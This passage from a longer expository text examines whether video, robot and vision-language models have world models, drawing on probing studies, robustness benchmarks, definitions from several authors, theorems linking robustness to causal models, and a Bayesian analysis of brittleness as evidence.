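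### What probes find inside video models

A model can fail a test even when its activations contain the information it needs. As described earlier, Punzo and colleagues probed V-JEPA for physical information using Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). They also probed several other video models and used a second benchmark, IntPhys 2.

On IntPhys 2, their probe gave each of the four videos in a scene a plausibility score. A scene counted as correct only if

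$$\min(\text{scores of possible videos}) > \max(\text{scores of impossible videos})$$

Two of four videos can take the top two places in six equally likely ways, so random scores would succeed about 17% of the time. For MVP, guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The table gives each model's best result in percent. A linear probe receives one average vector for the whole video, while a temporal probe can compare different places and moments.

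| Model | Training task | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, temporal | MVP, linear | MVP, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict vectors for hidden parts | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | Reconstruct hidden pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | Generate video from noise | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

A probe could recover physical information from the activations produced by all three ways of training. VideoMAE did as well as V-JEPA 2 with the temporal probe, so predicting abstract vectors doesn't seem to be necessary. The IntPhys 2 test had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the order of the models on that test means little. Larger versions of a model weren't consistently better.

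The information was easiest to extract from the middle and later layers. With a small nonlinear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys 2 a quarter of the way through the network, which is no better than guessing, and 54% three quarters of the way through. Every layer is computed from the same video, so the network must have rearranged the information into a more accessible form.

#### Whether the probe found the answer or worked it out

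A temporal probe is a small neural network, so it might solve the problem itself instead of reading a solution that the video model had already computed. When Punzo and colleagues trained the same probe with shuffled labels, its score on IntPhys 2 fell to between 8% and 20%, close to guessing. This rules out success by memorising the format of the test, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed when the labels were correct. A comparison with an untrained network, like the one Garrido and colleagues used for surprise, would help measure that contribution.

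They also checked whether the probes relied on events over time. On MVP, replacing the whole video with a single frame lowered the temporal probes' scores by 72 to 84 points, and shuffling the frames lowered them by 14 to 49 points. On IntPhys 2, shuffling lowered most scores but made no difference for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2, with either the linear or the temporal probe.

Punzo and colleagues infer that some of the success on IntPhys 2 can come from cues unrelated to frame order. Such a cue needn't be a shortcut, because an object that is a cube in some frames and a ball in others has changed shape, whatever the order of the frames. But order is essential for judging whether a ball has passed through a brick or bounced off it.

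#### Information that a model does not use

A successful probe can show at most that a model's activations contain certain information, which the model may never use. A failed probe shows even less, because a different probe might succeed. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

V-JEPA 2 may contain information about whether events are physically possible that it doesn't use. In one run, a temporal probe on its activations classified 83% of individual IntPhys 2 videos correctly, while the model's prediction error was right 57.5% of the time in tests by Bordes and colleagues. The activations therefore seem to distinguish possible from impossible events much better than the prediction error does. But the probe was trained on 604 labelled videos from the same simulator, so it may have learned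 what violations look like there, and the two teams used different sizes of V-JEPA 2.

In related work on video generators, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* to test whether these systems learn laws of physics or only produce realistic pixels. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* that this work showed that a realistic appearance doesn't imply physical understanding. The same group argues in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. They had a generator produce several candidate videos and used V-JEPA 2 to help choose plausible ones. If a generator can produce a plausible video but often doesn't, judging it by its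 usual output underestimates what it can do.

These probes show that a network can acquire physical information from video without captions. None of them examined a vision-language model, so they don't show whether GPT-4o or Gemini has that information. The earlier experiments on matching points in pictures are more relevant, because the language model in them received useful visual detail and still answered badly. If the same is true of physical events, a low score on IntPhys 2 could mean that the model has the physical information but uses it poorly.

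### Robots controlled by vision-language models

Some researchers train vision-language models to control robots by outputting movements instead of words. Physical understanding should matter more for these vision-language-action models, since they have to reach for things and pick them up. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten of them in a simulator with a robot arm, changing one aspect of each task at a time.

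On average, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, and starting the arm in a different position lowered it by 60. Changing the background lowered it by 23 points. $\pi_0$, a well-known robot model, completed 94.2% of the original tasks but only 6.6% when the arm started elsewhere. The table gives success rates in percent for five models. Only the first model has both a camera on the robot's wrist and an external camera.

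| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Background changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

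When a camera moves, the bowl on the table stays where it is. A controller that represented the bowl's position in the room could allow for the new viewpoint, as a person does. These models mostly couldn't do this. But the researchers moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees, so the results aren't comparable with those for a two-pixel shift.

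The models coped better with extra objects on the table than with a change in the position of the object they had to pick up. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorised where the object would be. When the researchers removed the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks but much worse on long ones. Success fell almost to zero when they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and the robot often still went for the soup.

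These are the same two faults described for vision-language models. Moving the camera disrupted the robot's behaviour even though its task hadn't changed, and giving it an instruction for a different task often didn't change what it did. The second fault can occur without any gap in the robot's physical knowledge. If each training scene always came with the same instruction, a controller could learn the shortcut of acting on the scene alone and ignoring the words.

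Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes, without changing its architecture or training goal. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. The training and test scenes varied in the same ways, so these results aren't evidence that the model could handle an entirely new kind of change.

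WorldVLA is the only model in the table whose training included world modelling. It did worse than both NORA and OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera under every change in the table, but mostly better than OpenVLA. This shows that including world modelling in training isn't enough to make a robot robust. It may still help, since the models differ in many other ways that could affect the results.

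### Planners with explicit world models

In some systems, the world model is a separate component that researchers can point to. An encoder turns a picture into a vector $s_t$, and a predictor $P$ calculates what the vector will be after an action $a_t$. A planner then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_t c(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{with} \quad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

where $c$ is a cost that falls as the predicted state approaches the goal. The planner tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, carries out the first part of the best one, and then looks at the new picture and plans again. This is close to Craik's idea of a small-scale model.

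*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested three such planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent must push a block into a target position. On data like the training data, LeWM succeeded 94% of the time, PLDM 78% and DINO-WM 92%. The researchers then changed the scene's appearance, starting from a setting in which the planners already did worse. The table gives success rates in percent.

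| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of the block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the canvas colour doesn't affect how the block moves when the agent pushes it, but it reduced the success rates of LeWM and PLDM from about 50% to 6%. Changes in size or shape are less clear evidence of brittleness, since they can alter the physics of a push. DINO-WM's success rate fell by fewer points, mainly because it started lower. The scores under each change vary in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 attempts per condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

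These planners have a world model and still failed after a cosmetic change, so brittleness alone can't show that a system has no world model. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the planners' world models are poor and learned correlations in a narrow set of pictures instead of general facts about pushing. LeWM and PLDM learned their representations from Push-T data alone, so a new canvas colour was far outside their training data.

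The researchers also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans. Errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but within each level of familiarity the errors of the two groups largely overlapped, so average prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will work. A plan might succeed even if the predictor gets many details wrong that don't matter for the push, or fail because the predictor gets only the moment of contact wrong.

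The table includes no controller without a world model, so it can't show whether planners of this kind break more or less easily than other systems. An imitation-trained controller succeeded 75% of the time under the original conditions, but a fair comparison would require testing it under the same changes.

World models trained on large collections of video may be more robust. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues had a version of the model predict what would happen when a robot arm moved with its gripper closed around a cup. It correctly predicted that the cup would move with the arm, but its error grew over time, and it ended up placing the cup slightly too low. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) claims that the model can plan a robot's interactions with unfamiliar objects in new environments. Both accounts come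 from the model's developers.

By early 2026, most world models in robotics were video generators fine-tuned on robot data, according to *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (animajumdar, 2026). Nobody independent of the developers appears to have compared robot controllers built on video prediction with ones built on vision-language models under the same small changes. That comparison would most directly test whether learning to predict the world makes a robot less brittle.

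### Predicting the next internal state

Comparing finished robots doesn't separate the effects of training goals, data, cameras and architecture. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the same basic transformer and changed its training goal. Their method, NextLat, works on token sequences and uses no images.

Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final internal vector after $t$ tokens. Ordinary training teaches it to predict the next token $X_{t+1}$ from $h_t$. NextLat adds a small network that takes $h_t$ and $X_{t+1}$ and predicts the transformer's next internal vector $h_{t+1}$. The combined training goal is to reduce

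$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{agreement}}$$

where $L_{\text{state}}$ measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one, $L_{\text{agreement}}$ measures how far apart the token predictions from those two vectors are, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The extra network shapes the transformer during training, and the transformer can then answer without it.

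If both predictions were perfect, one could start from $h_t$, predict a token, use that token to predict $h_{t+1}$, predict another token, and so on to the end of the sequence. The vector $h_t$ would therefore contain everything from the past that is useful for predicting the future. Teoh and colleagues call this a belief state and prove that it follows from the two conditions. They measured compactness separately, because the proof doesn't guarantee it and a vector that recorded the entire past would also qualify.

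The models were trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. When two routes to the same destination reach the same junction, a model should continue both in the same way, because the earlier turns no longer matter. The NextLat model gave identical continuations in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for an ordinarily trained model.

Forced detours are closer to a test of brittleness. The researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn at 75% of the turns, then checked whether the whole route was still valid. A model that kept track of its position could recover, while one that had mostly memorised routes would soon fail to produce valid ones. With ordinary training, 85% of routes were valid, compared with 95% for NextLat.

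A model trained to predict the next eight tokens, rather than only the next one, also reached 95%. Another method of predicting several tokens at once reached 87%. Predicting further ahead in the ordinary output could therefore improve robustness to detours as much as predicting an internal state did. The improvement may come from any training goal that makes the model keep track of what will matter later.

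The same pattern appeared in Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained with a prediction horizon of one step, NextLat solved 54.8% of the puzzles and multi-token prediction solved 39.2%. With a horizon of eight steps, they solved 58.7% and 57.3%. Ordinary training reached 33.1%. The large gains on routes and puzzles hardly carried over to general language tests, where a NextLat model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2% and the ordinary one 58.8%.

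### Recognising a scene and predicting it

A physical prediction starts from a description of the current scene. If the encoder places a ball in the wrong position, even a perfect account of collisions gives the wrong result. Changing the canvas colour probably disrupted how the Push-T planners encoded the scene, because the rules of pushing had not changed. The two-pixel shift also occurs before any physical prediction. Teaching a model more about motion would help with such errors only if it also taught the model to recognise the same scene under different appearances.

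A model could learn both from video. A camera that pans across a room shows the same chair from many angles and positions in the frame, so a model trained to predict the next frames may learn to treat them as views of one chair. But V-JEPA was trained on natural video of this kind, and its predictions still failed in the more complex scenes of IntPhys 2. Shifman and Weiss likewise found that training on large and varied image collections hadn't reliably made encoders ignore small shifts. Video prediction may help only with the kinds of variation that the training rewards the model for handling.

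Missing physical knowledge is thus a plausible cause of some errors about hidden objects, paths and collisions, especially in models from 2024 and 2025. It is a weak explanation for answers that flip under harmless changes, because systems trained to predict events also fail when only the appearance changes. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same videos, one to describe them and the other to also predict what comes next, then test both on the same shifted pictures and minimal pairs. If prediction training improved only the answers about physical events, the flips under small shifts would need a different fix.

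## The argument from brittleness to a missing world model

The planners that failed when the canvas changed colour had a component that predicted the result of each action, so few people would deny that they had a world model, even if it was a poor one. Vision-language models have no identifiable component of this kind, so anyone who claims that they have or lack a world model needs to define the term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for predictors of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

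### Three definitions

For Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, a world model is a predictor. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his definition: a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. With $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, such a system estimates

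$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and can use the estimates to plan. Knowing that a picture contains two butterflies would not meet this definition. The system would also have to predict that one will be left if somebody chases the other away.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask for less. Their formal account requires a network to represent only the current state, not the effects of actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera pictures into motor commands. Let $w$ be the real living room and $z$ the network's internal activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers a simplified state $m$ from the activations:

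$$g(z) = m = \varphi(w)$$

Here $\varphi$ maps the real room to the simplified state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Further conditions exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function could read $m$ from the camera picture, the network wouldn't have had to learn it. If such a function could read $m$ from the network's output, the task would have required the network to represent it. Li and colleagues call the world model causal if some aspect of the output depends on it, so that editing the robot's represented position changes how the robot steers.

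They reject accuracy alone as a test for a world model. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a table of memorised move sequences, and they think it is unhelpful to say that program has a model of the game.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's surroundings and guides the system's behaviour. If a cup stands between a lamp and a wall, the system's internal states for the three objects should be related in a way that matches this arrangement, and its success should depend on the match. A match that the system never uses doesn't count, because accidental matches are easy to find.

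The usual alternative to a world model is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb that each cover a few situations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the two can be hard to tell apart. Her main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Although the training data contained no description of the board, linear probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy. When researchers changed the activations for a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

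A group of student researchers then found that the network worked out the board through many local rules. One neuron's rule was roughly that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 already hold tiles, then B4, C4 and D4 now count as "yours". Some rules contradict others, but together they almost always give the right board. Othello-GPT seems to have a representation of the board that it uses, and a bag of heuristics that produces it. Whether that amounts to a world model depends on the definition:

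| Definition | What the system needs | Could a bag of heuristics qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor (LeCun) | The right next state for each action | Yes, wherever its predictions are right |
| Represented state (Li and colleagues) | A state that a simple probe can read and that affects the output | Yes, if the rules together keep track of the state |
| Mirrored structure (Millière and Buckner) | Internal relations that match the world's and on which success depends | Yes, at least for parts of the domain |
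| Mirrored structure, with global coherence | The same, in one consistent whole | No |

Millière and Buckner mention that some researchers would add a stricter requirement, that a world model be globally coherent. Another requirement is that the system can run the model "offline" to simulate what would happen, which brings the definition close to LeCun's.

### The argument and its advocates

The argument from brittleness has four steps:

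1. A system that answers from a world model changes its answer when, and only when, the relevant state of the world changes.
2. Vision-language models change their answers when nothing relevant has changed, and keep them when something has.
3. So they do not answer from a world model.
4. So they have no world model.

Marcus comes closest to making this argument, though about language models. He and his collaborator Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on about 150 examples, including questions about physical, biological and social situations. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, written before GPT-4 came out, he accepts that newer models had corrected some of the errors but sees no sign that they had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". His evidence is that individual failures disappear, but failures of the same general kinds remain easy to find. His argument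 is therefore an inference to the best explanation, which one counterexample would not refute.

In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Marcus collects cases in which AI systems produce the usual result instead of the requested one. Image generators asked for someone drawing with the left hand tended to put the pen in the right, and they set watches to ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements. Most of these systems generate images rather than answer questions about them, but their errors resemble those of the models that counted three stripes on an altered Adidas logo.

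LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. In the lecture at Brown, he argued that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions. Objections to the argument from brittleness therefore don't weaken his argument. But when a model changes its answer after a two-pixel shift, that is little evidence for his argument either, because the question involves no action or next state to predict.

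Mitchell is more cautious. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes a system that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels. She suggests that it had learned patterns of pixels from the original game rather than a general notion of a paddle or a ball. She is more tentative about today's language models, whose remaining brittleness she says is "possibly" due to much larger bags of heuristics. She finds no strong evidence that they have abstract world models, but she does not claim that they have none. She thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too.

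### A good model behind poor perception

A system can answer perfectly from its own picture of the scene and still be wrong. Write $m(x)$ for the scene that a model represents when it receives picture $x$, and $h$ for the step from that scene to an answer:

$$\text{answer} = h(m(x))$$

If perception is faulty, $m(x)$ and $m(x')$ can differ even though $x$ and $x'$ show the same two butterflies. Suppose that after the shift the model represents the pair as a single large butterfly. It answers "no", which is correct for the scene it has represented, so the error doesn't show that it lacks a world model.

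The opposite failure can arise in the same way. If the encoder gives two different photographs nearly the same vector, the model may represent the same scene for both and give the same answer.

The first step of the argument is therefore plausible for changes in the scene as the system represents it, but perturbation tests change or preserve the actual scene, which the system may represent incorrectly. An advocate could repair the step by adding the assumption that the system perceives the scene correctly. A flipped answer would then show only a fault in either the perception or the world model. Faulty perception is a serious possibility for shifts of a few pixels, because moving an image by one pixel can substantially change an encoder's output.

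The best reply is that coping with poor evidence is part of what a world model is for. A person who sees a cup through a dirty window doesn't conclude that it has become a bowl. Gao and colleagues count perception as one of the two stages of world modelling, and by their definition a flip does reveal a fault in the world model. But that fault is only that the model sometimes gets the current state wrong. The flip doesn't show whether the model can predict how butterflies move or what happens when one flies away.

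The reply also works better for video than for single pictures. In these tests the model gets the shifted picture on its own, without the earlier view that showed two butterflies.

### How people fail

Sensitivity to irrelevant details isn't enough to rule out a world model, since people have world models and show this sensitivity too. Millière and Buckner note that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable. People also solve a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task more easily when it concerns under-age drinkers than when it concerns letters and numbers, although its logical form is the same. Language models show similar effects. Visual illusions are a human counterpart to adversarial images, since they are designed to exploit how the viewer processes a picture, and nobody infers from them that the viewer has no model of the scene.

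These comparisons count against the general principle in the first step, but not every model error has a close human parallel. Moving a photograph by two pixels has no comparable effect on people. Miscounting the stripes is closer to a human mistake, because the wrong answer comes from relying on something that is usually true. But a person asked to count the stripes carefully would rarely get the altered logo wrong, whereas the models usually got it wrong even when told to check their answers.

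A fair comparison of people and models also requires similar test conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's point that people and machines often take the same test in different ways. In one study of long nested sentences, people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

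*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in comparing models with people. One is to read human traits into a model too readily. The other is to dismiss an ability because it doesn't take a human form, or to demand a standard that people don't meet. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this second error "anthropodenial" when people made it about animals.

### Alexander's exchange with Marcus

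Marcus wrote *What does it mean when an AI fails?* in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that new versions quickly fix most of the flaws Marcus finds. Alexander had taken six prompts that the original GPT-3 failed and found that a newer version got four of them clearly right. Davis noticed that this comparison included only questions the old version had got wrong, so it couldn't detect any that only the new version got wrong. The same selection could also make a system seem to improve when it hadn't. If a system answered every question correctly half the time at random, about half of its failures would disappear on a second try.

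Alexander replied by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3, and asking whether she had a world model. In his view, people have world models only approximately. He thinks that simple pattern-matching deepens into something like world-modelling as a network grows, and that people partly lose the ability when they are dreaming or not concentrating. One child is a very small sample, and she may have failed for different reasons from GPT-3. But the example gives some reason to doubt that a system either has a world model or lacks one. If it is a matter of degree, a failure could indicate a weak world model as easily as a missing one.

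Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, which meant the bet could not have decided who was right.

They disagreed about where the trend would lead. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many and did better. Alexander saw no reason to conclude that the improvement would stop below human level. He gave a 66% chance that a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems before 2030.

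When a later model with the same basic design overcomes a failure, the failure can't have shown that the design rules out the ability. An advocate of the argument can either accept that the newer model has acquired all or part of a world model, or deny that the success came from one. Marcus took the second option and attributed the improvements to larger collections of human text. That position is consistent, but it treats correct answers as weak evidence for a world model and wrong answers as strong evidence against one. Marcus's version is still testable, because he would have lost his bet if he and Davis had been unable to find such failures easily.

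Recent results don't settle whether vision-language models lack a world model. GPT-6 Astra beat human volunteers on the hardest questions in *Video-Index*, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic predictions about pattern-matching. But those questions test accuracy, and a model can be accurate on average and still change its answer when the input changes slightly.

### Having an ability and using it

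A model might have a world model even if it did not use it to answer a particular question. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers often apply this distinction to language models' successes but seldom to their failures. They describe three things that can hide a competence.

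A test can demand something unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Models often did better when judged by the probabilities they gave the two sentences than when asked which sentence was better. A vision-language model could likewise represent a scene correctly but fail to convert that representation into the right letter or number.

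Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about home-made lamps, in which somebody "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps, the model ranked "jars" highest. With more steps and the same stored knowledge, it ranked the right answer, "glow sticks", highest.

The third possibility is interference. A small transformer can learn a general method for modular addition (clock arithmetic) and still get new sums wrong because memorised answers interfere. Millière and Buckner describe a similar finding in language models, where conflicting knowledge about the world can override a general circuit for solving syllogisms. The stripes on the altered logo may be another case. The model might be able to count them, but its knowledge that Adidas has three stripes overrides the count. Interference could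 also explain why VideoLLaMA3 reported that a ball had hit the dominoes when it had missed them.

Under any of these possibilities, a model that did not answer from a world model could still have one. Inferring that it has none also overlooks systems that use different methods on different occasions. Li and colleagues think that many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. They also suspect that people can find at most a "local" world model in a general-purpose system, one that operates only on certain kinds of input. A model's failure to count butterflies would then be weak evidence about how it represents a chessboard.

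None of this is evidence that a vision-language model has a world model. If critics of the argument could blame every failure on performance, no failure could count against competence. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn that performance explanations need independent support, which researchers rarely provide even when they study people.

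There is some evidence that vision-language models encode information that their answers don't show. Probes could identify a dog's breed from LLaVA's image vectors far more often than the model named it. But encoding a dog's breed requires much less than a world model, and the network may never use the information the probes detect.

The conditions for judging competence can also be too ideal. A model that counts butterflies correctly only when the picture lines up well with the patch grid has some ability to count, but a narrow one. Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are, and by that standard frequent flips in a model's answers are evidence against its competence.

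Brittleness may be better evidence against stable beliefs than against internal representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do represent the world, and they reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything these models do. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, partly because that depends on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be explained by goals. A model that answers yes to one wording of a question about a picture and no to another may represent the picture both times, but it's hard to say what it believes.

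### Theorems about robustness and world models

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, seems at first to support the argument from brittleness. They proved that any system able to make good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of which things cause which and with what probabilities. They measure the quality of decisions by regret:

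$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the score, $\pi$ is the system's rule for turning observations into decisions, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible rule. Regret is zero if the system's rule scores as well as $\pi^*$.

How a system should respond to a change depends on what causes what. Suppose a system judges whether a shop is open by whether its windows are lit. Opening the shop causes the lights to go on, but switching on the lights does not open the shop. If the system learns that the owners now leave the lights on all night, it should stop relying on the lights. If it learns that more shops are closing early, it should still use the lights but expect fewer open shops.

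The proof assumes that someone can test the system under every local change, and under random mixtures of such changes, and record where its decision switches. A local change alters one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. Richens and Everitt reconstruct the causal model from these switching points. The reconstruction is exact for almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider if the system has zero regret, and for small regret the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

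The result applies to tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the thing being judged, such as answering questions about pictures. Richens and Everitt include moving objects within images and adding noise among the changes they consider, so the tests on vision-language models are relevant.

But the theorem runs from robustness to a causal model:

$$\text{robust} \Rightarrow \text{has a causal model}$$

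The theorem shows that a robust system must have learned a causal model. The argument from brittleness depends on the converse, that a system with a causal model would be robust. Because the theorem applies only to robust systems, it implies nothing about what a brittle system has learned.

Richens and Everitt also prove, in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any known change of the kind they study. But a system that has such a model must also know what has changed and use the model correctly. Telling GPT-5.1 that its pictures had been rotated hardly improved its answers about relations. It may have lacked a good enough model of what rotation does to a picture, or it may have had one and not used it, and the theorem is consistent with both.

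Richens and Everitt's result also has a very demanding condition, since the system must cope with local changes to every variable in the environment. They expect that a system which copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model. A vision-language model that is only partly robust could therefore have a partial world model, a possibility that the conclusion "they have no world model" rules out.

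A later theorem concerns LeCun's kind of world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to $n$ successive parts. On each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is now a failure rate. They prove that the agent's choices reveal the probability $P$ of each transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

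$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 51$, the largest possible error is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one. So an agent that does even moderately well on goals this long must have a fairly accurate predictor of what its actions will do, even if it often fails.

The same study found an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even perfect decisions by such an agent reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Answering one question about one photograph is closer to this case than to a plan with 51 parts. So how well a model answers such questions presumably doesn't establish whether it has a predictor.

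The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, which rules out faulty perception. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. In the earlier proofs, the agent receives a label for its goal or for the change in its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label and examines what a successful agent must then store in memory. Both extensions start from an agent that succeeds, so they don't justify inferring from an agent's failure that it lacks a world model.

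### Brittleness as evidence

An observation that doesn't prove a conclusion can still make it more likely. How much more depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the observation. Suppose that a model without a world model has a 0.95 probability of being brittle, and that one with a world model behind faulty perception has a probability of 0.70. These numbers are invented. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, should then move to

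$$P(\text{no world model} \mid \text{brittle}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.70 \times 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

The shift from 50% to 58% is small because both hypotheses lead us to expect brittleness. It's the same problem as with Marcus's bet.

Much of the dispute is over the 0.70. Someone who thinks a world model would prevent nearly all such errors might put it at 0.10, which would make the result 90%. People ignore small shifts, which supports a low number. The planners that failed when the canvas changed colour are evidence for a high one, although they had learned from a narrow set of pictures.

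With the original numbers, robustness would be more informative than brittleness. A model that turned out not to be brittle would have a world model with probability

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.5}{0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

This agrees with the direction of the theorem by Richens and Everitt. The test would have to include edits that change the right answer as well as edits that leave it the same.

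Additional examples of brittleness add less evidence than they seem to. If ten brittle results were independent, each would multiply the odds of a missing world model by $0.95/0.70$, or about 1.36, and together they would raise a probability of 50% to about 95%. But a single weak encoder could cause all ten. In that case, once we had seen the first result, we would expect the other nine under either hypothesis, so they would add almost nothing. Failures with different likely causes are stronger evidence. Marcus's list has some of that variety, and because his GPT-3 examples were in text, no image encoder could have caused them. However, those examples are evidence about a language model from 2020, not a vision-language model.

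### Failures that would discriminate better

Better evidence of a missing world model would be a failure that is likely without one and unlikely with one, even if perception is poor. Contradictory answers about the same picture are a good candidate. Suppose researchers shift a picture of two butterflies slightly, and a model then denies that there are two. They could ask it, in separate conversations, how many there are and how many would remain if one flew away. If it answers "one" and "none", it is wrong but consistent, and it may have misperceived the picture and then reasoned correctly. If it answers "two" and "none", its answers can't both be true of any scene.

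Faulty perception can't easily explain such contradictions, because in a typical model the encoder produces the same vectors for an image whatever the question. If the contradictions had a probability of 0.80 without a world model and 0.20 with one (these numbers are again invented), finding them would raise an undecided person's confidence that the model lacks a world model from 50% to 80%.

In the butterfly example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself in this way by giving opposite answers to two wordings of the question. This is stronger evidence against a single stable representation of the scene than the model's change of answer after the two-pixel shift. It isn't decisive, because the model may have represented the scene well and misused the representation under one of the wordings.

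Looking inside the model could separate those cases. Millière and Buckner describe a method for when a language model chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. Researchers train a probe to detect whether the model represents the subject as singular or plural. If the probe detects "plural" when the model makes the error, they edit the activations towards "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, the error probably came from a false representation of the subject.

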